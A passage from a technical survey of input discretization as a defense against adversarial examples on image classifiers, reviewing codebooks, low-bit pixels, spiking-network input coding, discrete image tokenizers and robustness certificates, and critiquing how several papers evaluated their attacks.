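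Rounding to two levels also makes the background of every digit completely black. Vaishnavi, Cong and colleagues (2019), in *Can Attention Masks Improve Adversarial Robustness?*, suggested that the black background is what matters. They masked out the background in GTSRB and in MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and reported a gain of over 20% for adversarially trained classifiers on MS-COCO. Their result doesn't rule out the simpler explanation, since rounding an MNIST image also erases most perturbations in the strokes.

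The Fashion-MNIST figures are almost certainly wrong. Chen and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 99.10% for the undefended network. With the codebook, both networks have the same four accuracies as on MNIST, to the second decimal, although the images are different and the budget is 0.1 instead of 0.3. Perhaps the program loaded the MNIST digits by mistake, since the two datasets share a file format, or someone copied the rows.

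*Content-Adaptive Pixel Discretization to Improve Model Robustness* (Feng, Feng and Prakash, 2020) repeated the Fashion-MNIST experiment. None of its networks exceeded 90.54% accuracy on clean images. Adding the two-codeword codebook to an adversarially trained network lowered its accuracy under attack from 69.80% to 66.69%, so discretization seems to fail even on grayscale pictures of clothes.

### What fitting adds on photographs

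Plain rounding is the right baseline for the codebooks on color images. Rounding to eight levels per channel leaves 512 possible colors, close to the 500 in the largest codebook. Each cell again gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under attack, both without retraining.

| Dataset and training | Eight even levels per channel | 500 fitted codewords |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 83.66% / 9.12% | 91.21% / 9.01% |
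| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 86.51% / 46.80% | 86.99% / 46.77% |
| GTSRB, ordinary | 95.06% / 18.28% | 96.82% / 15.49% |
| GTSRB, adversarial | 93.08% / 74.46% | 93.98% / 75.54% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 88.10% / 30.80% | 92.10% / 34.80% |
| ImageNet, adversarial | 94.00% / 12.90% | 94.80% / 16.00% |

Fitted codewords improved clean accuracy every time, so they represent the images better. Under attack, they made almost no difference to accuracy on CIFAR-10, lowered it for one of the GTSRB networks, and raised it by three or four percentage points on ImageNet. The k-medoids codebooks did about as well as the frequency-based ones. With 300 codewords, for example, the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network scored 46.68% under attack.

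With 300 codewords, r was 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, so any two codewords differ by at least 17 in some channel. An attacker with a budget of 8 therefore can't change the codeword assigned to a pixel that lies exactly on one. But most colors in a photograph lie between codewords, and the attacker can change the codeword assigned to many of those pixels.

Using fewer codewords widens the gaps between them, and this raised accuracy under attack on networks with ordinary training. A CIFAR-10 network retrained on just two colors scored 46.70% under attack at a budget of 2/255, with a clean accuracy of 68.50%. Adversarial training without a codebook worked better, giving 45.50% at four times the budget with a clean accuracy of 87.25%.

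The effect was reversed on adversarially trained networks, where accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 24.40% with two codewords to 39.50% with 50 and 46.90% with 300. Chen and colleagues suggest that these networks already keep images far from their decision boundaries, so losing image detail hurts them more than wide gaps between codewords help. As the codebook grows, the results approach those of the same network without discretization.

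When Chen and colleagues adversarially retrained a CIFAR-10 network on images with 50 colors, it withstood nearly 100% of attacks on its training images but no more than 50% on test images. Other researchers had already seen such a gap without discretization, and reducing images to 50 colors didn't close it. Chen and colleagues explain that training corrects the network's answers for the discretized images an attacker can produce from the training set, but those an attacker can produce from a test image may be quite different.

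### Two conclusions from similar figures

The paper first appeared in May 2018 as *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Data-Specific Discretization*, and claimed gains on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet as well as MNIST. By the time Chen and colleagues presented it at a security conference in June 2019, they had changed the title to refer to the limitations of discretization. They now argued that the method is unlikely to work on any but the simplest datasets, although the reported figures were largely the same.

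There is some evidence that codebooks help. Adding one raised accuracy under attack in all eight rows of the results table. For the adversarially trained ImageNet network, it nearly tripled accuracy under attack and lowered clean accuracy by about two points.

But most of these gains are small. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network still failed on more than 92% of images at a quarter of the usual budget. For the adversarially trained network, the gain of 1.4 points is 140 of the 10,000 test images. All the figures are also upper bounds. Those with a codebook are probably looser, because the attacker had exact gradients for the undefended network but only approximate gradients through the codebook.

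The figures for the ordinary ImageNet network are the least reliable. The undefended network keeps 27.50% accuracy after a one-step attack, but would probably lose nearly all of it in a longer one, as happened on CIFAR-10 in the thermometer experiments. The network with a codebook might too. A one-step test also favors the codebook, since BPDA tends to need more steps.

The negative conclusion fits the evidence much better, but the accuracy tables alone don't establish it, because they show only that two ways of choosing codewords failed, and a third might work. To argue that no other way will work, Chen and colleagues count how many discretized images an attacker can reach from each original.

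They also limit their conclusion to networks that have poor robustness to begin with. The results don't show why this condition is needed. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, the ordinary networks gained more from the codebook than the robust ones did, though the ordinary networks were tested at a smaller budget on CIFAR-10.

### Repeating the tests without gradients

Feng and colleagues provide a check on whether the small gains are real. They trained new networks and attacked them with PGD, using the softmax-weighted substitute wherever there was a fixed codebook. They also ran Square Attack, which tries random changes to the image and needs only the network's output scores. They ran it with 1,000 steps per image on 500 test images, so its results have a standard error of about one to two percentage points.

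The table shows accuracy under attack for their adversarially trained networks, to which the codebook was added after training. RESISC45 contains satellite and aerial photographs of 45 kinds of landscape, and Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The attack budget is 0.3 for MNIST, 4/255 for Imagenette and 8/255 for the other datasets.

| Dataset | PGD, no codebook | PGD, codebook | Square Attack, no codebook | Square Attack, codebook |
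|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87.47% | 93.85% | 83.8% | 87.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 51.72% | 52.91% | 62.6% | 58.8% |
| GTSRB | 78.24% | 81.16% | 81.0% | 82.6% |
| RESISC45 | 43.89% | 46.27% | 63.8% | 63.8% |
| Imagenette | 75.97% | 78.70% | 89.2% | 88.4% |

Under PGD, the codebook seems to help by one to three points on every set of photographs. Under Square Attack, it helps only on GTSRB, and by less than two points. Square Attack is the weaker attack here, so its results don't establish how robust the networks are. But it works the same way on both versions of a network, while PGD has to approximate the gradient of the version with the codebook. The gains on photographs may therefore come mostly from PGD being slightly less effective against that version. On MNIST, the codebook helped under both attacks.

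When the codebook was added after ordinary training, accuracy under PGD was 0.00% on CIFAR-10 and RESISC45 and 0.66% on Imagenette, but 25.91% on the GTSRB traffic signs.

Square Attack also undermined one of the MNIST results. With ordinary training and a codebook added afterwards, the network's accuracy was 77.37% under PGD and 78.0% under Square Attack, close to the 75.35% that Chen and colleagues reported. After retraining on two-color images, accuracy rose to 79.79% under PGD but was only 1.6% under Square Attack. The corresponding 80.91% in the earlier paper is therefore probably an artifact of the attack it used. Both networks received images discretized in the same way, so the codebook alone does not determine how robust a network is.

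### A codebook for each image

An image usually has a narrower range of colors than a dataset. Feng and colleagues give two examples: a stop sign is mostly red and white, while a flamingo against water needs a pink that would lie close to red in a shared codebook. Choosing codewords separately for each image might therefore allow wider gaps between them without losing much of the picture.

*Defending against Whitebox Adversarial Attacks via Randomized Discretization* (Zhang and Liang, 2019) combined this idea with random noise. The defense samples pixels from the image, adds noise to them, and picks some of them as codewords. It then adds noise to every pixel and replaces each one with the nearest codeword. On MNIST at a budget of 0.1, accuracy under attack rose from 12.0% to 94.4%. On ImageNet, without retraining, accuracy under attack was three to five times that of an adversarially trained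 InceptionResNet.

That ImageNet comparison sets a low bar, since Chen and colleagues measured only 5.20% for a network of the same kind. The attack Zhang and Liang used was also weak, because it relied on a method that had worked poorly against thermometer encoding. They replaced the discretization with a smooth blend of codewords in both the forward and backward passes, then tested the resulting images on the real defense.

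Feng and colleagues cluster the colors of a small version of each image, then discard any codeword closer than 3ε to one already accepted. Two pixels that start on neighboring codewords can then each move by ε toward the other and still be at least ε apart. But the attacker can influence the codebook, because the defense computes it from the perturbed image. To limit this influence, the defense first blurs the image, using less blur where it detects strong edges.

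They retrained adversarially with the defense in place. For the attack, they treated the discretization as the identity function, which had worked better against their method than a substitute like the one Chen and colleagues used.

| Dataset | Attack | No defense | Codebook per image | Codebook per image and blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 51.72% | 50.14% | 51.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | Square Attack | 62.6% | 65.0% | 56.2% |
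| RESISC45 | PGD | 43.89% | 45.24% | 53.33% |
| RESISC45 | Square Attack | 63.8% | 60.4% | 50.6% |
| Imagenette | PGD | 75.97% | 79.90% | 80.71% |
| Imagenette | Square Attack | 89.2% | 91.0% | 91.4% |

On CIFAR-10, giving each image its own codebook made almost no difference to accuracy under PGD. Feng and colleagues attribute this to the images' low resolution, which leaves little detail to lose to blurring. On RESISC45, the full method raised accuracy under PGD by more than nine points, mostly because of the blur. Under Square Attack, however, the same network scored 50.6%, slightly below its PGD accuracy and 13 points below the undefended network. Feng and colleagues attribute the difference between the network's two scores to the small sample. The 13-point gap is harder to explain that way, and it suggests that PGD overstates the gain.

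Among the photographic datasets, fitted codebooks worked best on Imagenette. The codebook alone raised accuracy by four points under PGD and about two under Square Attack, and clean accuracy rose from 93.58% to 94.75%. The perturbation budget was 4/255, half the budget used on CIFAR-10, and PGD ran for only ten steps.

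## Experiments with low-bit pixels, spikes and learned tokens

Engineers also discretize images for reasons unrelated to security. Coarse pixels suit low-precision hardware, spiking neural networks transmit signals as pulses, and some vision-language models process an image as a sequence of tokens. Researchers have reported robustness for all of these systems, but the measured robustness depends heavily on whether the attack was adaptive.

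### Four levels per channel

Panda, Chakraborty and Roy (2019), in *Discretization based Solutions for Secure Machine Learning against Adversarial Attacks*, trained networks on images with 4 to 256 levels per color channel, replacing each value with the middle of its bucket. They combined this with binarized networks, whose weights and activations are all +1 or −1. The only attack they used was white-box FGSM. The perturbation budgets in the table are 8/255, 16/255 and 32/255 for CIFAR-10 and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for MNIST.

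| Dataset | Levels | Network and training | Clean | Small budget | Medium budget | Large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 256 | Full precision, ordinary | 86.5% | 61.1% | 55.2% | 47.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | Full precision, ordinary | 82% | 79.1% | 79.3% | 39.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | Binarized, ordinary | 81% | 80% | 80% | 36.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | Full precision, adversarial | 83.1% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 43.9% |
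| MNIST | 256 | Full precision, ordinary | 98.2% | 75.9% | 38.5% | 26.4% |
| MNIST | 4 | Full precision, ordinary | 97.8% | 97.4% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| MNIST | 4 | Binarized, ordinary | 96.4% | 96.4% | 60.7% | 62.3% |

On CIFAR-10, four levels seem to give almost complete protection at twice the usual perturbation budget, even without adversarial training. Doubling the budget made no difference here, although it should let an attacker push about twice as many pixels across a threshold.

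The figures make sense if the attack altered images that were already rounded, and the program then rounded them again. With four levels, each bucket is 64 values wide on the 0 to 255 scale, and rounding places a pixel in the middle of its bucket, 32 from the edge. The second rounding therefore always removes a change of 8 or 16, and of the three budgets only 32 can move a pixel to another bucket.

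The MNIST results fit this explanation too. A rounded pixel can't leave its bucket at 0.1, and it reaches the same neighboring bucket at 0.2 as at 0.3, so accuracy should be nearly equal at those two larger budgets. If the attack had started from the original digits, a black pixel would have stayed in its bucket at 0.2 but could have left it at 0.3, because the first threshold is at 0.25. The small losses at 8/255 on CIFAR-10 must have some other cause.

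A real attacker changes the image before the defense rounds it, when many pixels are close to a rounding threshold. When Chen and colleagues attacked this way, rounding barely protected an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, even against perturbations of 2/255. Panda and colleagues themselves write that withstanding multi-step attacks requires adversarial training.

Binarizing the network had no consistent effect. With 256 pixel levels and the smallest perturbation budget, the binarized network did worse than the full-precision one on CIFAR-10 (55.1% against 61.1%) and better on MNIST (89.4% against 75.9%). Panda and colleagues reason that a binarized network has jagged decision boundaries, which make useful gradients hard to generate. This difficulty would raise measured accuracy even if the network were no more robust.

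### Preprocessing hidden from the attacker

Rakin and colleagues responded to BPDA by restricting the attacker. Their defense passes pixels through tanh, an S-shaped function, normalizes each batch of images to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, or does both, and then applies a 15-level thermometer code. A special circuit is supposed to keep the preprocessing secret. The attacker may know the weights and training data but may not send gradients through the preprocessing or approximate it, which excludes adaptive attacks.

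Each cell in the table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under LS-PGA at perturbation budgets of 0.3 on MNIST, 0.047 on SVHN and 0.031 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset | Added preprocessing | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Normalization | 99.23% / 98.05% | 99.4% / 98.64% |
| MNIST | Tanh | 99.56% / 69.55% | 99.5% / 94.42% |
| SVHN | Normalization | 81.16% / 47.71% | 45.50% / 93.48% |
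| SVHN | Tanh | 96.56% / 49.39% | 96.11% / 95.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | Normalization | 79.27% / 10.69% | 53.61% / 75% |
| CIFAR-10 | Tanh | 90.36% / 46.14% | 89.52% / 86.61% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 90.42% / 43.5% | 90.18% / 83.6% |

With normalization and adversarial training, the SVHN network correctly classified 45.50% of clean images and 93.48% of attacked ones. The LS-PGA attack uses the true label to compute its perturbation, so the network had probably learned to recognize the label from the perturbation.

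Normalization may also have shrunk the attack's budget on MNIST. MNIST pixels have a standard deviation of about 0.31, so dividing by it stretches the pixel range from 1 to about 3.2. If the budget of 0.3 was applied after this step, the attack could change each pixel by less than a tenth of the range. This would help explain the defense's impossibly high accuracy at a nominal budget of 0.5.

The secrecy would be hard to maintain anyway, because the attacker is allowed to see the training data before and after preprocessing, and plotting one against the other would reveal the tanh curve. PGD doesn't need the curve, because tanh always rises with its input, so ignoring it leaves the sign of every gradient unchanged. Rakin and colleagues write that they also had reasonable success against the attack by Athalye and colleagues, but they give no figures.

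### Pixels as random spikes

A spiking neural network runs for several time steps, and its neurons send each other only 0s and 1s. Each neuron keeps a running total of its weighted inputs, called its membrane potential, which usually leaks a little at each step. When the total passes a threshold, the neuron sends a 1 (a spike) and resets.

One way to feed an image into a spiking neural network is Poisson coding, which draws a new random number between 0 and 1 for each pixel at every time step and sends a spike if the pixel value exceeds it. This resembles a thermometer code with random thresholds. A ten-level thermometer code always gives a pixel at 0.66 six 1s, while ten steps of Poisson coding usually give it between five and eight, in random positions. The main alternative, direct coding, feeds in the ordinary pixel value at every step, so only the neurons' outputs are discrete.

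Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020), in *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, argued that spiking networks naturally resist attack, partly because Poisson coding discretizes the input. They tested small CIFAR-10 networks with seven steps of PGD at 8/255. Under a white-box attack, the spiking network's accuracy was only 3.8%, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network of the same shape. Under a transfer attack, the accuracies were 16.0% and 9.3%. On CIFAR-100, the spiking network did worse than the ordinary one under the white-box attack, with 6.3% accuracy compared with 8.5%.

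Sharmin and colleagues partly adapted the attack to the spiking network by replacing the neurons' slopes with smooth approximations and treating the average of the spikes as the pixel value. But the resulting gradients seem to have been poor. In a separate test, PGD examples made on an ordinary network cut a spiking network's accuracy to 9.7%, while examples made on another spiking network of the same design cut it only to 17.0%.

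The 2022 paper *Rate Coding or Direct Coding* found that accuracy under attack was up to about 20% higher with Poisson coding than with direct coding. It attributes the difference to a weakness in the attack, which is ineffective because the attacker has to approximate the gradient of the spike generator.

Poisson coding also adds a lot of noise. Over T time steps, the average of a mid-gray pixel's spikes has a standard deviation of

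$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{T}} = \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{T}}$$

which is 0.05 for the 100 steps that Sharmin and colleagues mostly used on CIFAR-10, already more than the attacker's 0.031. They found that cutting the number of steps from 150 to 50 raised accuracy under a transfer attack by about five percentage points, and credited coarser discretization. But fewer steps also mean more noise. *RSC-SNN* (2024) argues that Poisson coding is in theory equivalent to randomized smoothing, a defense that relies on averaging over random noise.

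Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Controllable Stochastic Quantization Encoding for Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks*, made the amount of noise adjustable. Their encoder divides the pixel range into N intervals and rounds each value at random to the level just above or just below it:

$$P(\text{round up}) = xN - \lfloor xN \rfloor$$

The average is always x, and the variance is at most 1/(4N²). With N = 1 this is Poisson coding, and as N grows it approaches direct coding. Increasing N makes the levels finer and also reduces the noise, so varying N doesn't separate the two effects either. The table gives accuracy for one architecture on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size.

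| Training | Coding | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | PGD, 50 steps | Auto-PGD, 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Direct | 94.05% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 10.00% |
| Ordinary | Random rounding | 88.95% | 9.19% | 6.06% | 18.63% |
| Adversarial | Direct | 91.18% | 18.64% | 15.17% | 16.04% |
| Adversarial | Random rounding | 89.03% | 22.43% | 18.18% | 33.32% |

Averaged over all of Liu and colleagues' attacks, the adversarially trained network gains more than six points of accuracy. Under the strongest attack on each version, the gain is three points. Auto-PGD inflates the average. At ten steps, it was stronger than PGD against the directly coded network but much weaker than PGD against the network with random rounding. Auto-PGD adjusts its steps according to whether the loss is rising, and random inputs make the loss vary even when the image stays the same.

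### Changing only the surrogate gradient

Every spiking neuron is a step function, so training, like BPDA, replaces its gradient with the slope of a substitute curve, called a surrogate gradient. Attackers commonly reused the surrogate from training. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that this can make attacks ineffective, so that networks seem more robust than they are.

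In *Attacking the Spike*, Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) measured how the choice of surrogate gradient affects attack success, keeping the network and its forward pass the same. All their networks use direct coding, so the results concern discrete neurons and don't directly test discrete pixels. The table shows how often Auto-PGD succeeded at a budget of 0.031 on images that the network had classified correctly.

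| Training | Dataset | Least effective surrogate | Most effective surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | CIFAR-10 | 17.4% | 94.6% |
| HIRE | CIFAR-10 | 31.3% | 98.5% |
| HIRE | CIFAR-100 | 26.2% | 95.9% |
| Adversarial, with generated images | CIFAR-10 | 34.1% | 56.0% |

*HIRE-SNN* (2021) introduced HIRE, a training method that adds crafted noise to the inputs to bring out the supposed inherent robustness of spiking networks. On CIFAR-100, attacks using the surrogate associated with HIRE's own training succeeded on 68.0% of images. An evaluator who used only that surrogate would have counted 32% of the images as robust, compared with about 4% using another surrogate. On CIFAR-10, the same HIRE surrogate was the most effective. An attacker therefore can't know in advance which surrogate will work best and has to try several.

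*Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) does this with an ensemble attack, which runs PGD with a range of surrogates. The ensemble attack reduced one network's accuracy to 19.65%, compared with 26.51% under an attack designed for spiking networks. The spiking-specific attack, from *Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Bu, Ding and colleagues, 2023), computes gradients from how often neurons fire.

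Surrogates differ in sharpness as well as shape. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, mostly use

$$g(u) = \frac{\alpha}{2\left[1 + \left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}\alpha u\right)^2\right]}$$

where u is the distance of the membrane potential from the threshold and α sets the sharpness. With α = 2, the slope is 1 at the threshold and 0.09 at a distance of 1. With α = 20, it is 10 at the threshold and 0.01 at a distance of 1. The sharper curve imitates the step better, but gives almost no gradient for neurons far from their thresholds.

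Wang and colleagues therefore set α separately for each neuron, time step and image, and update it during the attack. In its simplest form, α is a constant divided by the running average of |u|, so neurons that stay far from their thresholds get a flatter curve. The next table shows attack success rates on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255. All three columns use the version of PGD that Wang and colleagues designed for inaccurate gradients. HART is an earlier attack that uses both the rate and the timing of spikes.

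| Neurons and coding | Clean accuracy | Surrogate from training | HART | Adaptive sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky, direct coding | 78.69% | 75.11% | 79.49% | 88.44% |
| Parallel, direct coding | 77.37% | 78.62% | 43.43% | 98.56% |
| Leaky, Poisson coding | 71.81% | 60.64% | 63.60% | 62.84% |

The parallel neurons, which have no reset, looked about as robust as the leaky ones until the surrogate improved. Two methods previously reported as improvements did worse than the plain training surrogate on the directly coded leaky network. These were the attack by Bu and colleagues and the surrogate from *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025), which depends on the membrane potentials. Wang and colleagues ran 100 steps and point out that previous comparisons stopped at ten, which favors attacks that make rapid progress early on.

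The Poisson row is the best evidence for spike-coded inputs. Wang and colleagues also averaged the gradient over repeated random encodings, a technique called expectation over transformation, so the attack accounted for both the spikes and the randomness. It still succeeded much less often than on the directly coded network. However, the attack ran for only 50 steps, and Poisson coding lowered clean accuracy by seven points. The average of a mid-gray pixel's spikes over the four time steps also has a standard deviation of 0.25, eight times the perturbation budget, so this noise could easily account for the attack's lower success rate.

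### Learned codebooks

Discrete image tokenizers also use a codebook, but its codewords stand for learned features instead of colors. An encoder network turns the image into a series of vectors, and the tokenizer replaces each vector with the nearest codeword. TiTok, for example, represents a 256 by 256 image with 128 tokens from a codebook of 8,192 codewords. Another model then uses the tokens to classify the image or answer questions about it.

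A tokenizer lacks the protection that a pixel codebook gives to pixels far from a threshold. The perturbation passes through a deep network before the vectors are quantized, so the perturbation budget puts no simple limit on how far a vector moves.

Bhagwatkar, Rish and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers*, compared two white-box attacks. The first needs no labels and ignores the codebook. It pushes the encoder's vectors h as far as possible from where they started:

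$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \sum_i \| h_i(x+\delta) - h_i(x) \|^2$$

The second attack targets the whole system, raising the loss on the correct answer and treating the codebook step as the identity on the backward pass. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also fine-tuned the encoder on examples from the first attack, leaving the codebook and everything after it unchanged. The table gives accuracy at 4/255 with the UniTok tokenizer, before and after fine-tuning at 8/255. In VQAv2 and OK-VQA, a language model uses the tokens to answer questions about photographs.

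| Task | Tokenizer | Clean | Label-free attack | End-to-end attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Original | 67.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ImageNet | Fine-tuned | 58.3% | 61.5% | 23.6% |
| Imagenette | Original | 99.2% | 1.4% | 0.0% |
| Imagenette | Fine-tuned | 97.8% | 97.4% | 82.7% |
| VQAv2 | Original | 73.2% | 38.1% | 8.5% |
| VQAv2 | Fine-tuned | 62.7% | 62.9% | 46.6% |
| OK-VQA | Original | 59.6% | 24.9% | 0.8% |
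| OK-VQA | Fine-tuned | 49.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |

Discrete tokens gave the original classifiers no protection. After fine-tuning, the label-free attack did no noticeable damage, so testing with it alone would have suggested nearly perfect robustness, but the end-to-end attack cut ImageNet accuracy to 23.6%. Thermometer networks trained against LS-PGA had shown the same gap between the attack used in training and a stronger one. With tokens, however, much of the gain survived the stronger attack. That gain came from adversarial training of the encoder, since the codebook had not changed.

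Bhagwatkar and colleagues also counted how many of TiTok's tokens the label-free attack changed. At 4/255, even attacks that failed to fool the classifier changed about 125 of the 128 tokens. The original codebook therefore absorbed almost none of the perturbation, and the classifier could sometimes give the right answer from almost entirely different tokens. After fine-tuning at 8/255 or more, the average number of changed tokens fell to zero because the encoder had become stable enough to keep its vectors assigned to the same codewords, at least under the attack used in training.

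They also trained one TiTok classifier against the end-to-end attack. It reached 79.4% accuracy on Imagenette at 2/255, compared with 64.4% for label-free fine-tuning. The paper also reports 64.4% for a different classifier, so the comparison may not be fair. End-to-end training also specialized the tokenizer for that classification task. In a retrieval test, the original tokenizer scored 71.8% on clean images, while the new one scored 15.2%.

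## Proofs and certificates for discretized inputs

Better attacks have lowered the measured accuracy of most discretization defenses, but a proven guarantee holds against later attacks too. Discretization should make proofs easier, because an attacker can produce only a finite number of discretized inputs from each image, and for some images only one.

### Images made of well-separated colors

Chen and colleagues begin with idealized images, for which they can prove that a codebook works. They assume k true codewords, any two of which are at least Γ apart. Each pixel starts as one of these colors, and noise moves it by at most Γ/8. For simplicity, they also assume that all codewords are equally common and that the probability of noise of size t is proportional to e^(−t²/σ²).

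The defender doesn't know the true codewords and estimates them by picking the most frequent colors in the training images. If Γ is greater than 16ν, each estimate is very likely to lie within ν of the true codeword. In Chen and colleagues' formula, ν depends on the noise and the amount of data, and equals σ√(ln k) with unlimited data. They prove that, under these conditions, no attack with a budget of up to 5ν can change the codeword the defense assigns to any pixel.

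The proof is easiest to follow in sixteenths of Γ. Noise moves a pixel up to 2/16 of Γ away from its true codeword. The attacker moves it less than 5/16 farther, because ν is less than Γ/16. The estimated codeword is off by less than 1/16. In the worst case these add up to

$$\frac{2}{16}\Gamma + \frac{5}{16}\Gamma + \frac{1}{16}\Gamma = \frac{\Gamma}{2}$$

so the attacked pixel is less than Γ/2 from the right codeword. Every wrong codeword started at least Γ away, and the same three effects can bring it closer by less than Γ/2. The right codeword is therefore still the nearest.

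With codewords at 0 and 1, as in MNIST, Γ is 1. The proof then allows noise of 0.125, estimates that are off by almost 0.0625, and a budget of almost 0.3125, slightly more than the usual 0.3.

The factor of five comes from how Chen and colleagues divide Γ. The same argument works for any budget below 3Γ/8 − ν, so the defense can tolerate a larger budget as the codeword estimates improve, whereas 5ν shrinks.

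The proof covers the discretization but not the classifier that follows it. The classifier receives estimated codewords instead of the true ones, and it must still classify the image correctly when each true color has shifted by up to ν. Chen and colleagues can therefore guarantee only the classifier's accuracy under the worst such shift, which might be low if the classifier is sensitive to these shifts.

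This is still far easier than resisting an attack. All pixels with the same true color shift together, and the defender fixes the codebook before the attacker acts. If the assumptions hold, clean and attacked images become identical after discretization, so the defender can find the robust accuracy by measuring accuracy on clean discretized images.

Real images don't meet the assumptions exactly. Even in MNIST, some pixels along the edges of strokes are close to 0.5, and an attacker can choose their codewords. CIFAR-10 fits the assumptions much less well because its colors don't form separate clusters.

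Feng and colleagues prove that choosing a codebook for each image can give stronger guarantees than a fixed codebook on some datasets.

### Checking every reachable image

Chen and colleagues also devised a certificate for real images, which doesn't need the idealized model. For each pixel x, it lists the codewords that an attacker might be able to reach. If c* is the nearest codeword, the list is

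$$C(x) = \{\, c : \|x - c\| < \|x - c^*\| + 2\varepsilon \,\}$$

The budget counts twice because the attacker can move the pixel ε away from c* and ε closer to c at the same time. With codewords at 0 and 1, the list contains both only if the pixel is within ε of 0.5. A pixel at 0.3 can change its codeword at a budget of 0.3 but not at a budget of 0.1.

Certifying an image then requires running the classifier on every combination of listed codewords. If all the predictions are correct, no attack within the budget can succeed on that image. An MNIST image with ten changeable pixels has 1,024 combinations, and one with 30 has more than a billion. Chen and colleagues gave up on images with more than 2³⁰ combinations at budgets of 0.05 and 0.1, and they lowered this limit to as little as 2²⁵ at larger budgets. The table gives their results for the 10,000 MNIST test images.

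| Budget | Certified | Some combination misclassified | Too many combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98.1% | 1.9% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 97.43% | 2.14% | 0.43% |
| 0.1 | 96.43% | 2.27% | 1.3% |
| 0.15 | 69.01% | 1.81% | 29.18% |
| 0.2 | 24.96% | 0.66% | 74.38% |
| 0.25 | 10.37% | 0.15% | 89.48% |
| 0.3 | 4.31% | 0.02% | 95.67% |

With two gray codewords, an attacker can produce every listed combination, so a misclassified one is either an adversarial example or an ordinary mistake. At a budget of 0.1, accuracy on the test images under the best possible attack must therefore lie between 96.43% and 97.73%. At 0.3, the same reasoning gives a range of 4.31% to 99.98%.

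The collapse at larger budgets reflects the limits of enumeration, not a failure of the codebook. Raising the budget from 0.1 to 0.3 widens the range of changeable pixel values from 0.4–0.6 to 0.2–0.8. At the larger budget, an adversarially trained network with the codebook kept 97.24% accuracy under PGD. The certificates apparently apply to the same network, so its true robust accuracy could be close to 97.24% or far below it.

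Chen and colleagues also convert the test results into a bound that holds with 99% confidence for all images from the same source. The bound is 94.97% at a budget of 0.1 and 4.24% at 0.3. Their formula multiplies the certified share by 0.985, but the inequality they cite justifies subtracting 1.5 percentage points instead. This correction barely changes the bound at 0.1 but lowers it to 2.8% at 0.3.

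They compare their 96.43% with 94.18%, which they give as the best certified accuracy at the time for a budget of 0.1. Zhang and Liang cite a higher certified accuracy of 97.7%, which Gowal and colleagues later achieved in a 2018 paper using interval bound propagation. This method represents each pixel by the range of values it could take and computes the resulting range of every number in the network, layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the right class is higher than the highest possible score for any other, the image is safe. The ranges are wider than necessary, but computing them takes about as long as running the network twice.

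Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, train networks using interval bounds and adversarial examples, then certify them with a slower, more precise verifier. They do not discretize the input, and they report the following results.

| Dataset | Budget | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.25% | 98.53% |
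| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.85% | 93.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 53.69% | 35.84% |

SortNet, a network with a specially constrained architecture, does better on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 40.39% certified accuracy. The codebook certificate trails by about two percentage points on MNIST at 0.1 and by 90 at 0.3.

Much of the difference in how easily networks can be certified comes from their training. Melis and colleagues also tried to certify an ordinary adversarially trained MNIST network that was 93.83% accurate under attacks with perturbations of up to 0.3. Their verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images within its 1,000-second limit.

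Interval bounds could also replace enumeration for a network that follows a codebook. Both ends of a black pixel's range, 0 and 0.3, round to 0, so only the gray pixels whose rounded values can change would still reach the network as ranges.

### Adding noise before discretizing

Zhang and Liang obtained certificates for randomized discretization, which adds Gaussian noise to each pixel before replacing it with the nearest codeword. The noise gives each image a probability distribution over possible discretized versions. If the distributions for the clean and attacked images are similar enough, the classifier's predictions on the two must also be similar.

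They measure the difference between two distributions p and q by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_u p(u) \ln \frac{p(u)}{q(u)}$$

It is zero when the distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. A bound on it becomes a bound on accuracy in five steps:

1. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a change of size δ in one color value contributes δ²/(2σ²) to the divergence. For an image with n color values, the total is at most nε²/(2σ²).
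2. Applying the same function to both images can't increase the divergence, so discretizing them can only reduce it.
3. The classifier is also a function of the image, so the divergence between its predictions can be no larger than the divergence D between the discretized images.
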